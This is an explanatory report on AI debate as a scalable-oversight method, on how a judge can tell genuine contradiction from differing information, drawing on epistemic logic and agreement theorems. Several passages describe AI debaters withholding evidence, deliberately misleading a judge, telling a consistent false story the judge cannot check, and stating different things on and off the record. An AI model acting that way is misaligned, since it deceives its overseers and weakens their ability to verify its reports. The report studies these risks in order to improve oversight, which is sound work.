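# Telling real contradiction from differing information in AI debate

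## Debate oversight and the reasons two AI systems disagree

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is hard for their supervisors to check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which debater won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback to a system that knows more, or can do more, than whoever gives the feedback.

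In the debate game, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the transcript of the question, answers and statements, and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Its main purpose is training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that plays the game repeatedly and learns from the rewards, in the hope that honest answers earn the most reward and the model becomes honest as a result. In the original proposal, the trained model can then answer questions without an opponent or a judge.

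### Why disagreement should lead to the error

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. But if Alice's total is false, her count for the lower half or the upper half of the range must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points out which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This takes about thirty splits for a range of a billion numbers, and the judge otherwise only has to add and subtract.

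The error is therefore where the debaters disagree, provided Bob can tell which half is false. A second game from the same paper shows why that condition matters. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely claims that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it alone, the judge may take the colour as settled. Bob's silence is evidence because he sees the same photograph as Alice. If the right half of his copy were covered, the judge could learn nothing from his silence about that half, and if he denied Alice's claims about it, he might only be guessing.

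For language models, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a looser rationale, that an argument between two agents may expose logical inconsistencies. That may happen, but two debaters arguing for opposite answers contradict each other from the start, and the judge still has to find the source of the contradiction.

### What the judge lacks and what a debater lacks

Two information gaps matter in debate oversight. The judge gap is information that the debaters have and the judge lacks, while the debater gap is information that only one of the debaters has.

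Most debate experiments deliberately give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person on hard questions, so Irving and colleagues used debaters that knew more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters that reasoned better. Their two debaters saw the whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With pixels from a debate, in which the lying debater had to commit to a false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater for 88.9% of the images. Later experiments used a text instead of an image. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote from a source that the judge had not read.

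Researchers disagree about how widely such results apply. Buhl and colleagues note that debate has improved accuracy where the debaters had more information than the judge, but that the gain had not yet generalised to set-ups with little or no such asymmetry. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls information asymmetry a poor proxy for a difference in capability. Irving raised the underlying question in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asking along which dimension the debaters know more.

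All of that concerns the judge gap. The original design allows almost no debater gap. Both debaters receive the same question, they can run on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, observes that existing debate theory treats the debaters as abstract computational agents and does not formalise how their knowledge differs. Young separates three cases: both models know what matters, only one does, or each knows part of it and the best answer needs both parts.

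Outside the laboratory, debaters can easily have different information, since two agents in one company may have access to different logs, files or tools. Letting them talk may not close this gap. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that the information may be too complex for the channel, time may be too short, or an agent may have an incentive to withhold what it knows. They expect incentives to become the more important obstacle as systems improve. Debate creates an incentive to withhold information, because a debater who volunteers a fact that helps the other side may lose.

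### Five sources of conflicting answers

Suppose someone asks two systems whether last night's database backup succeeded. System A has the log of the scheduler, the program that starts the backup job. The log shows success, and A answers yes. System B has a storage listing with no new file in it and answers no. At least five things can make two systems' answers differ like this, and several can apply at once.

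The obvious reason for disagreement is different evidence. A would probably say no if it had only the listing, and B would probably say yes if it had only the log. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) tries to isolate something close to this cause. It holds the model, the task and the random seed fixed and varies only the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and tools. It then compares what the model reports about its progress, the ways the task might fail, and the best next step. Any difference must come from the harness, though a harness can change more than the evidence the model receives.

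Two AI systems can also appear to contradict each other because they read the question differently. If the question is whether a database backup succeeded, A may take "succeeded" to mean that the job finished without an error, while B takes it to mean that the database can now be restored from a file. Both answers can then be true. Agreeing on what the word means would settle the matter, but swapping logs might not.

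Random variation in sampling needs no second system at all. A language model usually draws each piece of its output from a probability distribution, so one model with one prompt can answer yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) measures this by starting two independent runs of an agent from the same state and scoring, step by step, how far their actions contradict each other, with less weight on later steps. Call the weighted total D and its expected value U. The paper derives a bound on large disagreements:

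Pr(D ≥ √U) ≤ √U

If U is 0.04, for example, the chance that the total reaches 0.2 is at most 20%. The two runs have identical information at the first step, so none of the contradiction there can come from differences in evidence. Some of the later contradiction might, because runs that act differently will also receive different information.

Two systems can also draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. If the log shows that the job finished with a warning, one system may judge the backup usable and the other may judge it unusable. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) models this with agents that moderate online content. Each agent looks at the same item, decides whether to keep or remove it, and reports its reasoning, values and confidence. Agents with different values can reach opposite decisions even when they have all seen the full item.

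The last source of disagreement is deliberate falsehood. B may deny that the file exists while knowing that it does. Hammond and colleagues define deception as taking actions designed to mislead others, and agents have a reason to do this when they have different information and different interests. Experiments have found signs of a gap between what a model states and what it holds to be true. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), some models' public statements differed from their off-the-record ones under certain social relationships that the experimenters set up. This doesn't prove lying, since a model might be adapting to its audience. A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can require every report to be locally accurate and still not control what else the transcript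 conveys.

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers, even the same one, so that neither would have to lie. Many experiments assign the sides instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), for example, has two models argue for opposite answers before a judge model. A debater in this setup may defend an answer it would reject if asked privately, which is why *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measures the models' beliefs before the debates begin. When sides are assigned, the mere fact that the debaters contradict each other gives no information about the world, because the experimenters arranged the contradiction.

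Counts of disagreement between models usually don't separate these causes. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz asked five frontier models to rate 1,000 user-submitted claims, and for 63% of them, the models did not all agree. Yang and Wang (2026) warn that equal accuracy can conceal disagreement. Two models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right will disagree on 40% of them if their errors never overlap. Figures like these show that conflicting answers are common, but not how many of the conflicts would remain after the models exchanged evidence.

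### Three versions of the backup question

The backup question has three versions in which A first answers yes and B answers no, but the facts behind those answers differ from version to version.

1. The backup job now writes to a new location. A's log names the new location, and B's listing covers the old one. Both records are correct.
2. A and B have read the same storage listing. A reports a new file in it, and B reports none.
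3. A's log states that the job wrote the file to a particular location. B has a complete listing of that very location, made after the job finished and with nothing deleted in between, and the listing is empty.

The versions differ in the effect of pooling. Pooled information is everything the parties' information implies when combined, and logicians call the knowledge it yields distributed knowledge. In version 1, pooling ends the dispute because B sees that its listing covers a folder the job no longer uses, and withdraws its answer of no. This is an **information-based disagreement**, meaning one that ends once the parties have the same information. Both records were right, but B's answer was false because B had inferred a failed backup from a missing file. A judge would find no lie or blunder in version 1. At most, B claimed more than its listing could support, and the original proposal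 provides for that by having the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it.

In version 2, both systems already have the listing, and they contradict each other about its contents. This is a **genuine inconsistency** if they mean the same thing by "a new file" and both stand by their reports. Claims are genuinely inconsistent when, understood in the same sense, they cannot all be true and the parties still maintain them after pooling their information. If A counts a half-written temporary file and B does not, the disagreement doesn't qualify because they are using the phrase in different senses. It also doesn't qualify if A looks again and withdraws its report, because nobody maintains the false claim any longer. In logic, claims "cannot all be true" when no possible state of the world fits everything that both sides hold.

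In version 3, as in version 1, the two systems have seen different records, but here pooling the records reveals a conflict. A file that the job wrote to that location, and that nobody deleted, must appear in a complete listing of it, so either the log or the listing is wrong. As long as A vouches for the log and B for the listing, they contradict each other, even though both may have reported their records faithfully and reasoned well. If they instead agree that one of the records must be faulty, they no longer disagree, but the log and the listing still contradict each other. A debater gap therefore doesn't guarantee that a disagreement is due only to missing information.

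Someone responsible for the database would want to know which version they were in. In version 1, they should point B at the new folder. In version 2, a person can open the listing and look. In version 3, they should look for the faulty record and treat the backup as missing until they find it.

Konigsberg's *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* uses "genuine disagreement" for something close to the opposite of genuine inconsistency. It defines the term using a common prior P, the single probability distribution that two agents would share before either saw any evidence. The agents genuinely disagree about an event E when P(E | Π₁) ≠ P(E | Π₂), where Π₁ and Π₂ stand for what each has observed. Konigsberg considers this disagreement valuable because it signals that one agent has evidence the other lacks. This report calls it an information-based disagreement, as in version 1. Konigsberg contrasts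 it with pseudo-disagreement, which comes from differences between the models or from random sampling.

### What the transcript leaves open

A judge who sees only the transcript cannot tell the three versions apart from the opening answers, because these are identical. The judge needs to know which records each answer is based on, which location each record covers, and whether the listing is complete. The debaters can supply this information in later statements, but the judge has only their word for it. Suppose the facts are those of version 3 and A wants to win. A can claim that backups now go to a different folder, which B's listing does not cover. An honest A would argue the same thing in version 1, and B cannot refute it because B has never seen the scheduler log.

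Irving and colleagues saw a form of this problem. They wrote that debate works only if the material debaters reveal cannot be a lie, and that no useful debate about a coin flip is possible if nobody ever reveals the coin. A judge who can open the log and read the location can disprove A's story about a new folder. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether a judge uses a critique as an opportunity to verify or takes it as testimony. A judge who has only a transcript about someone else's log files has mostly testimony. Cross-examination, which means questioning a copy of a debater that has not seen the later part of the debate, can catch a debater whose story changes, but in versions 1 and 3 each debater can keep to one story and still contradict the other.

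## What pooling information does to a contradiction

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, has an exact account of pooling. It represents an agent's information by the situations, called possible worlds, that the agent has not ruled out. The agent knows whatever is true in all of those worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not have a hen in it, and may or may not have a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks, so Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen, and she knows that there is a hen. The dog never barks, so she can't rule out either remaining world, and she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

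Pooling the information of several agents means taking the intersection of their sets, which keeps only the worlds that no agent has ruled out. One agent's evidence against a world is enough to rule it out for the whole group. A statement is distributed knowledge in the group if it is true in every world in the intersection, even if no single member knows it.

### The backup question as sets of worlds

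Suppose the backup job writes either to the old folder or to the new one, and either produces a file there or does not. That gives four possible worlds. System B has a complete listing of the old folder with no new file in it, which rules out only the world where the job produced a file in that folder. The table shows three logs that system A might have.

| What A's log shows | Worlds A has left | Worlds B has left | Worlds left after pooling |
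|---|---|---|---|
| The job wrote a file to the new folder | new folder, file | old folder, no file; new folder, file; new folder, no file | new folder, file |
| The job started, and its settings name the new folder | new folder, file; new folder, no file | the same three | new folder, file; new folder, no file |
| The job wrote a file to the old folder | old folder, file | the same three | none |

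The first log gives version 1 of the backup question, where pooling shows that the backup succeeded. Pooling would settle the question even with a less detailed log. If the log recorded only that the job wrote a file somewhere, A would have two possible worlds left, one for each folder, and B's listing would rule out the old folder. Together, the log and the listing would show that the file is in the new folder, which neither system could tell from its own information.

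With the second log, pooling leaves the question open because the combined evidence fits both a success and a failure. A's yes and B's no both claimed more than the evidence supported. Once they have compared records, both should say they don't know. If they still answer yes and no, their answers are inconsistent even though their records are compatible.

The third log is version 3, and no world fits both records, so the intersection is empty. It is also empty in version 2, where A and B give opposite reports of one listing. An empty intersection therefore means that something the parties supplied is wrong, which could be a faulty record or a false report of an accurate one.

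The test works only on the debaters' evidence, not on their answers, because "yes" and "no" have no world in common in any version. It is harder to apply if a debater withholds evidence, because the pooled set may then look open when it isn't. It is also harder to apply if the systems exchange only probabilities, as in agreement theorems.

### Why belief can conflict when knowledge cannot

In epistemic logic, an agent can know only what is true (Kφ → φ), so the actual world is always among the worlds an agent has not ruled out. Because the actual world is in both A's set and B's set, it is also in their intersection, so pooled knowledge can never be inconsistent, however many agents contribute.

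Beliefs can be consistent and still be false. Logicians usually assume that at least one possible world fits each agent's beliefs, but the actual world need not fit them. Two agents can each have consistent beliefs even if no world fits both sets. If A claims to know that there is a file in the old folder and B claims to know that there isn't, at least one of them is mistaken about knowing it, but the logic doesn't identify which.

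Pooled belief also becomes useless when the intersection is empty. The standard definition counts a statement as believed if it is true in every remaining world, so when no worlds remain, every statement counts as believed. A program that pooled the two records in version 3 would conclude both that the backup succeeded and that it failed. The logician Lindqvist calls this an explosion.

Logicians have tried to prevent it in different ways. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) first merges the agents' observations, then works out what the group should believe about things that nobody can currently see. In its model, observations always match the actual state of the world, so they cannot conflict. This method would handle version 1, but not version 3, where one of the records is faulty.

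Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024), in *Variations on distributed belief*, allow for conflict by looking for maximally consistent subgroups, whose beliefs are consistent together but would become contradictory if any other member were added. A group "cautiously" believes a statement if every such subgroup believes it, and "boldly" believes it if at least one does. In version 3, A and B each form their own subgroup. The pair boldly believes that there is a file in the old folder and also boldly believes that there isn't, but it doesn't boldly believe the two combined in a single statement. It cautiously believes only what A and B agree on. A judge would get back the two sides of the debate from bold belief and their common ground from cautious belief, but would still have to find the error.

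### A conflict that only pooling reveals

Pooling can also uncover a disagreement that isn't visible in the parties' answers. *Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini and Rozplokhas, 2025) describes a committee of four that has to decide whether a research project is fundable. All four accept that a project is fundable if and only if its idea is innovative and its consortium is of high scientific standard. Ann believes the idea is innovative, and Cath believes it isn't. Bob believes the consortium is of high standard, and John believes it isn't.

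Ann and Bob don't conflict, and together they can deduce that the project is fundable. Cath and John don't conflict either, but together they can deduce that it is not fundable. The pooled information of all four is inconsistent about both the idea and the consortium.

Suppose a judge asks each member separately whether to fund the project. Ann doesn't know because she has no view of the consortium, and Bob doesn't know because he has no view of the idea. Cath and John each say no, since failing one condition is enough to reject the project. The judge hears two abstentions and two matching answers, and may well conclude that the committee agrees. To find the conflict, the judge would have to ask for reasons.

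Lorini and Rozplokhas also measure how strong such a conflict is. Every belief has a weight, and the group's weight for a belief is the sum of its members' weights. The strength of the disagreement is the smallest total weight that someone would have to remove to make the group's beliefs consistent. If Ann, Bob, Cath and John hold their beliefs with weights k₁, k₂, k₃ and k₄, the strength is

min{k₁, k₃} + min{k₂, k₄}

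because the cheapest repair drops the weaker belief from each clashing pair. Say that Ann's weight is 3, Bob's is 2, Cath's is 1 and John's is 5. Dropping Cath's belief costs 1 and dropping Bob's costs 2, so the disagreement has strength 3. What remains is an innovative idea and a weak consortium, and the project is not fundable.

The same method gives the strength of a conclusion, which is the largest total weight that could be removed, no matter where from, without losing the conclusion. Suppose each member holds the rule with weight 4, so that it has weight 8 in any pair. Ann and Bob's conclusion is lost if Bob's belief, which has weight 2, is removed, so its strength is 1. Cath and John's conclusion survives unless both of their beliefs, which have a total weight of 6, are removed, so its strength is 5. Their case is stronger partly because one failed condition is enough to reject a project.

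These numbers measure how firmly the members believe things, which may have little to do with whether they are right. A false belief held firmly will outweigh a true one held weakly. Adding the weights also assumes that the members are independent, as Lorini and Rozplokhas acknowledge. If two copies of one model had read the same log, adding their weights would count the same evidence twice.

### Statements that sharing makes false

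A group can have distributed knowledge of a statement that its members could never all come to know by talking. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows this with the statement "p is true and agent 1 does not know it". In the backup example, let p be "the file is in the new folder" and let agent 1 be B. At first, A knows that p is true and B knows that it doesn't know p, so their pooled information implies the whole statement. Once A tells B where the file is, B knows p and the statement is false, so talking can never lead both of them to know it.

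Ågotnes and Wáng distinguish two operations that are easy to confuse. The first, written D_Gφ, checks whether φ was true, before anyone shared anything, in the worlds that the group G has left after pooling. The second, R_Gφ, replaces each member's set of worlds with the intersection of all the members' sets and then checks φ. The statement about B's ignorance can pass the first check but never the second. Sharing information can change whether statements about what the parties know are true, but it can't change plain facts about the world, such as the file's location.

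If B says in its first turn that it has no evidence of a new file, and in its third turn that A's log is good evidence of one, B has not contradicted itself. A program that checks the transcript for contradictions would still report one if it put both statements in a single undated list.

The judge also needs to know whether the sharing has taken place. Ågotnes and Wáng assume that outsiders know when a group shares its information, though not what its members learn, as when people see a group go into a closed meeting. A judge who saw A and B still disagreeing after such a meeting could conclude that missing information was not the cause, provided they had shared everything. Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026), in *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, drop the assumption. In their example, Anne knows p and Bill knows that if p is true then q is true. After they share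 what they know, both know q. Cath doesn't know that they have talked, so she still thinks Anne might not know q. A judge in Cath's position who sees A and B disagree cannot tell whether they have already pooled their information, and so cannot tell whether pooling it would end the disagreement.

### Information that the parties cannot state

Debaters pool their information by making statements, which may not carry all of it. Logicians have studied this problem through the principle of full communication, which holds if everything that is distributed knowledge in a group follows logically from statements that individual members know. Ågotnes and Wáng note that the principle does not always hold.

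A puzzle in *Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) can be adapted to show what pooling information does to a contradiction. A closed box contains a penny and a quarter, each lying heads or tails up. Alice learns which way the penny lies, Bob learns which way the quarter lies, and Charles learns only whether the two coins match. None of them knows how both coins lie, but any two can work it out together.

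Suppose Alice and Charles share a language with a word for the quarter but no words for the penny or for matching. Alice cannot say what she has learned about the penny, and Charles cannot say whether the coins match. Their combined information still determines how the quarter lies, because only one state of the box fits both sets, but nothing either of them can say implies it.

In extreme cases an agent lacks the words for what it knows, but more often saying it all would take too long. Baltag and Smets (2021), in *Learning What Others Know*, point out that expressing everything an agent knows may take a huge formula, and that in some languages no formula can do it. The order of announcements also matters, because one announcement can leave an agent unable to express information it could have expressed before. Baltag and Smets therefore model a different kind of sharing, in which one agent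 reads another's entire database. In the backup example, A would read the storage listing instead of B's summary of it.

Some logicians think that agents should pool only what they know. In *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, Dong (2024) argues that the standard intersection combines all of the agents' information, including information that doesn't amount to knowledge for any of them. Dong defines a narrower operation that passes on only what the sender knows. An agent may learn less from this operation than from the full intersection, but never more. The narrower operation is closer to an ordinary debate, so two debaters who have told each other everything they can may still disagree solely because some information never reached the transcript.

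Real systems don't see every logical consequence of what they know, so A and B could also exchange every record they have and still disagree because one of them has missed an inference. The possible-worlds model assumes that agents do see every consequence, an idealisation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the problem of logical omniscience.

### Finding the claims that conflict

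When the intersection is empty, the first step is to find a small set of claims that produces the conflict. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use minimal unsatisfiable subsets for this. These are sets of claims that cannot all be true together, but that become consistent if any one claim is removed. In version 3 there is one with five members:

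- the job wrote a new file to the old folder;
- nobody has deleted it;
- the listing covers the whole of the old folder;
- the listing dates from after the job finished;
- the listing contains no new file.

Without the second claim, for example, the other four can all be true, because somebody may have deleted the file before the listing was made. The set contains five claims for an investigator to check and leaves out everything irrelevant, such as when the job started.

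Comparing claims two at a time can miss a contradiction among three or more. Suppose Alice reports that the penny lies heads up, Bob reports that the quarter lies heads up, and Charles reports that the coins differ. Any two of these reports are compatible, but all three together are not. He et al. prove that for every larger number of claims, there are also sets in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not.

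A consistent set of reports can also be false. If both coins lie heads up, but Alice wrongly reports tails and Charles wrongly reports that the coins differ, then all three reports are consistent with a penny lying tails up and a quarter lying heads up. If only Alice or only Charles had been wrong, the reports would have contradicted each other.

Forty claims have more than a trillion subsets, far too many to check one by one for conflicts. He and colleagues use an existing algorithm, QuickXplain, which splits the claims in half. If one half is inconsistent alone, the algorithm continues inside that half. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the algorithm holds one half fixed while it shrinks the other, and then does the reverse. With a perfect consistency checker, it finds a conflict of k claims among n in a number of checks proportional to k log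 n. For five conflicting claims among forty, that means on the order of a few dozen checks.

Choosing which claims to drop is harder. When there are several conflicts, a repair has to remove at least one claim from each, and finding the smallest such repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. He et al. use a greedy method that removes few claims but not always the fewest. Reasoning in richer logics can also be slow. For example, it is PSPACE-complete in Lorini and Rozplokhas's logic of weighted beliefs, so the known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the statements.

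No perfect consistency checker exists for claims in ordinary language, so He and colleagues use a language model and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. They report that their method kept substantially more valid claims than asking a model to judge the whole set at once, which tends to discard too much. The checker's reliability depends heavily on the model. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about where places lay on a fictional map. GPT-4o detected the contradiction 15% of the time, while o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, detected it about 99% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap shows that a fluent model can still miss contradictions.

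Even a perfect checker would not determine which claim to drop. He and colleagues aim to keep as many claims as possible, which is sensible for a program that summarises many documents and has no way to investigate them. But if three documents contain the same copied mistake and one has the correct figure, the repair that keeps the most claims drops the correct one. The funding committee has four repairs of equal size, each dropping either Ann's or Cath's belief and either Bob's or John's. Only dropping Cath's and John's makes the project fundable, so a judge should choose the repair by checking the idea and the consortium. In version 3, dropping any one of the five claims would resolve the contradiction. To find out which is false, somebody has to look in the folder, check the deletion records, or compare the listing's timestamp with the log's.

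## When two systems exchange probabilities instead of evidence

Two systems that cannot share their records can still tell each other how confident they are, and under strict conditions this is enough to end any disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability a person gives the event after seeing their evidence. The two people may have seen quite different evidence, and neither has to reveal it.

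The common prior ensures that any difference between the posteriors comes from evidence. Both people must also update by Bayes' rule. If someone's evidence leaves open a set of possible worlds C, called a cell, their posterior for an event E is

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

Each person's cells divide the possible worlds without overlapping, and the actual world is always in the cell the person has. Evidence can therefore be incomplete but never false. Each person knows what the other would see in every possible world, but not what the other has actually seen.

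An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. According to Aumann, two people's posterior probabilities become common knowledge when they tell each other those probabilities and trust each other.

The proof uses the smallest set of worlds that contains the actual world and consists of whole cells for each person. If person 1's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in all of person 1's cells within that set. An event with probability q₁ in every cell has probability q₁ in the whole set. The same argument with person 2's cells gives q₂. Under a common prior, the event has only one probability in the set, so q₁ = q₂.

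### Reaching agreement one number at a time

Aumann's theorem describes the agreement two agents must reach, but not how they reach it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis supplied a procedure in 1982 and restated it in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). The agents take turns announcing their current probability. After each announcement, the listener discards every world in which the speaker would have announced a different number. If the number of possible worlds is finite, the agents reach agreement after finitely many turns, because every informative announcement shrinks the set of worlds that are still publicly possible. When no announcement can shrink the set further, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

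Suppose there are nine equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 9, and the actual world is 1. Agent 1 can tell only whether the world is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Agent 2 can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. The question is whether the world is in {3, 4}.

| Turn | Speaker | Worlds the speaker has left | Announcement | Worlds now publicly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
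| 1 | Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where agent 1 would have announced 0 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where agent 2 would have announced 0 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 4, where agent 1 would have announced 1 |
| 4 | Agent 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | none |

Agent 1 announces 1/3 twice, and the repetition changes agent 2's mind. In world 4, agent 1 would have started with worlds 4, 5 and 6 as possibilities, used agent 2's announcement to rule out 5 and 6, and become certain. Because agent 1 stays at 1/3, agent 2 can rule out world 4. Agent 2 therefore has a good reason to change its probability, though a judge who saw only the numbers might think that agent 1 had been stubborn and agent 2 had given in.

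The example also shows why the theorem needs common knowledge. Before anyone speaks, each agent can work out the other's number. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 has 1234 and so must say 1/2. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 has either 123 or 456, and that agent 1 must say 1/3 in both cases. They still disagree, because these numbers aren't common knowledge. For all agent 2 knows, the world is 4, where agent 1 couldn't tell whether agent 2's number was 1/2 or 0.

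Here the agents reach the same answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence. The worlds that neither agent has ruled out are 1, 2 and 3, which also gives a probability of 1/3.

### Agreeing without finding the answer

Two agents can also agree on a probability without pooling any of their evidence. Suppose each agent sees a different one of two fair coin tosses, and the question is whether the coins match. An agent that sees heads announces 1/2, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. It would also have announced 1/2 after seeing tails, so its announcement reveals nothing about what it saw. Once both agents have announced 1/2, their posteriors are common knowledge and the exchange is over. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known for certain whether the coins matched.

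Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, show when two agents with a common prior can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event E are equal. There must be some event F at which it is common knowledge that neither agent can tell whether E occurred, and this must still be true once F itself is common knowledge. The coins meet this condition if F includes every possible outcome, because everyone knows from the start that neither agent can tell whether E occurred. A judge who hears two systems report the same probability therefore can't infer that they have combined what they know.

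A probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In Aumann's example, two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will next land heads, when every bias is equally likely beforehand. If one has seen a single head and the other a single tail, their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen one toss, both move to 1/2. But three heads and a tail also give 2/3, and one head and three tails also give 1/3. When neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, each may reasonably put more weight on their own evidence. If one had seen three heads and a tail and the other a single tail, pooling their tosses would give 4/7, not 1/2. The theorem still guarantees that their probabilities will eventually agree, provided they share a prior for how many tosses each of them would get.

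### What a lasting disagreement shows

If two agents have finished exchanging probabilities and still differ, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. They may have different priors. If one system expects most backups to succeed and the other expects most to fail, they can still assign very different probabilities after reading the same inconclusive log. The economist John Harsanyi argued that different priors have no rational basis, because people who have always had the same information should have the same probabilities. Aumann thought that his theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't find this conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Nielsen and Stewart show that Bayesians with different priors can keep disagreeing, or even disagree more, as their shared evidence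 increases.

Another possible cause is faulty updating. In the nine-world example, if agent 2 doesn't notice that agent 1's second 1/3 carries information, it will repeat 1/2 for as long as agent 1 repeats 1/3, even though they share a prior and neither has said anything false. But not all errors have this effect. Geanakoplos found the exact conditions under which agents who process information imperfectly still cannot agree to disagree. One condition is that the agents are "nondeluded", meaning that they never rule out the actual world.

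The opinions may also never have become common knowledge, perhaps because a message went missing or one agent doubts the other's honesty. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof uses assumptions that its usual statement leaves out. For example, the agents must not only share a prior but also have common knowledge of which prior it is and that both update on it by Bayes' rule. The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* adds that, in practice, an agent can learn from another's probability only if it knows exactly what the other could have seen, and that a single mistake ruins every later step. The post concludes that exchanging the evidence is usually easier.

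Faulty records violate the assumption that evidence is never false. *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem* (Tarbush, 2011) extends an agreement theorem to agents with false beliefs, but it needs further assumptions, such as that one agent is less informed than all the others. Describing the evidence more cautiously is simpler. In version 3 of the backup question, A's log has an entry for a file that is missing from B's listing. A's evidence is that the log has this entry, not that the file exists.

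Suppose both systems start by thinking a file is as likely to exist as not, and that the log is wrong 1% of the time and the listing 0.1% of the time, independently. A sees only the log, which records the file, and gives a 99% probability that it exists. B sees only the listing, which omits the file, and gives 0.1%. Each system can infer from the other's probability what the other's record shows, so after exchanging probabilities they both arrive at about 9%. This is closer to B's original estimate because the log is more likely to be wrong. The systems now agree, although the log and the listing still contradict each other.

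A judge also has difficulty knowing whether the exchange has finished. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational agents can repeat the same two conflicting probabilities for any given number of turns and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* proves the stronger result that any finite list of announcements, however odd it looks, could be the start of a dialogue between two rational agents with a common prior, with one exception. An agent who announces 0 or 1 is in effect claiming a proof, so if the other doesn't agree immediately, at least one of them isn't rational.

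The proof builds a suitable set of possible worlds by working backwards from the end of the dialogue. At each step it adds worlds in which the speaker would have made the same announcement whatever it had seen, so the announcement reveals nothing yet. If A answers the backup question with a certain yes and B with a certain no, the exception applies. If they answer 99% and 1%, it doesn't, and no finite list of further percentages strictly between 0% and 100% would show that either was at fault. A judge who also knows what each system could have seen has a better chance of identifying a fault, because the proof only works if those possible observations can be chosen freely.

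Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, give a criterion for showing from the record of a dialogue alone that two agents lack a common prior. A mixed sequence takes one of the two agents' probabilities at each stage. The dialogue fits a common prior if and only if every mixed sequence could have come from a single agent learning about the event. A single agent's probability may swing between 80% and 20% many times, but not forever. Two agents who stayed at 80% and 20% forever would therefore fail the test, but no judge could observe this because the dialogue would never end.

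### A betting test for a common prior

Economists can also test for a common prior with bets. When the number of possible worlds is finite, two agents have a common prior if and only if no bet exists that both expect to profit from in every world. A bet here is a list of payments between the agents, one for each world, and each agent calculates its expected profit in a world from the evidence it would have there. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* credits Morris, Samet and Feinberg with proving this result independently.

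Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that the backup succeeded, B thinks there is a 20% chance, and neither has any private evidence. B agrees to pay A £10 if the backup succeeded, and A agrees to pay B £10 if it failed. Each expects to gain £6, so they have no common prior.

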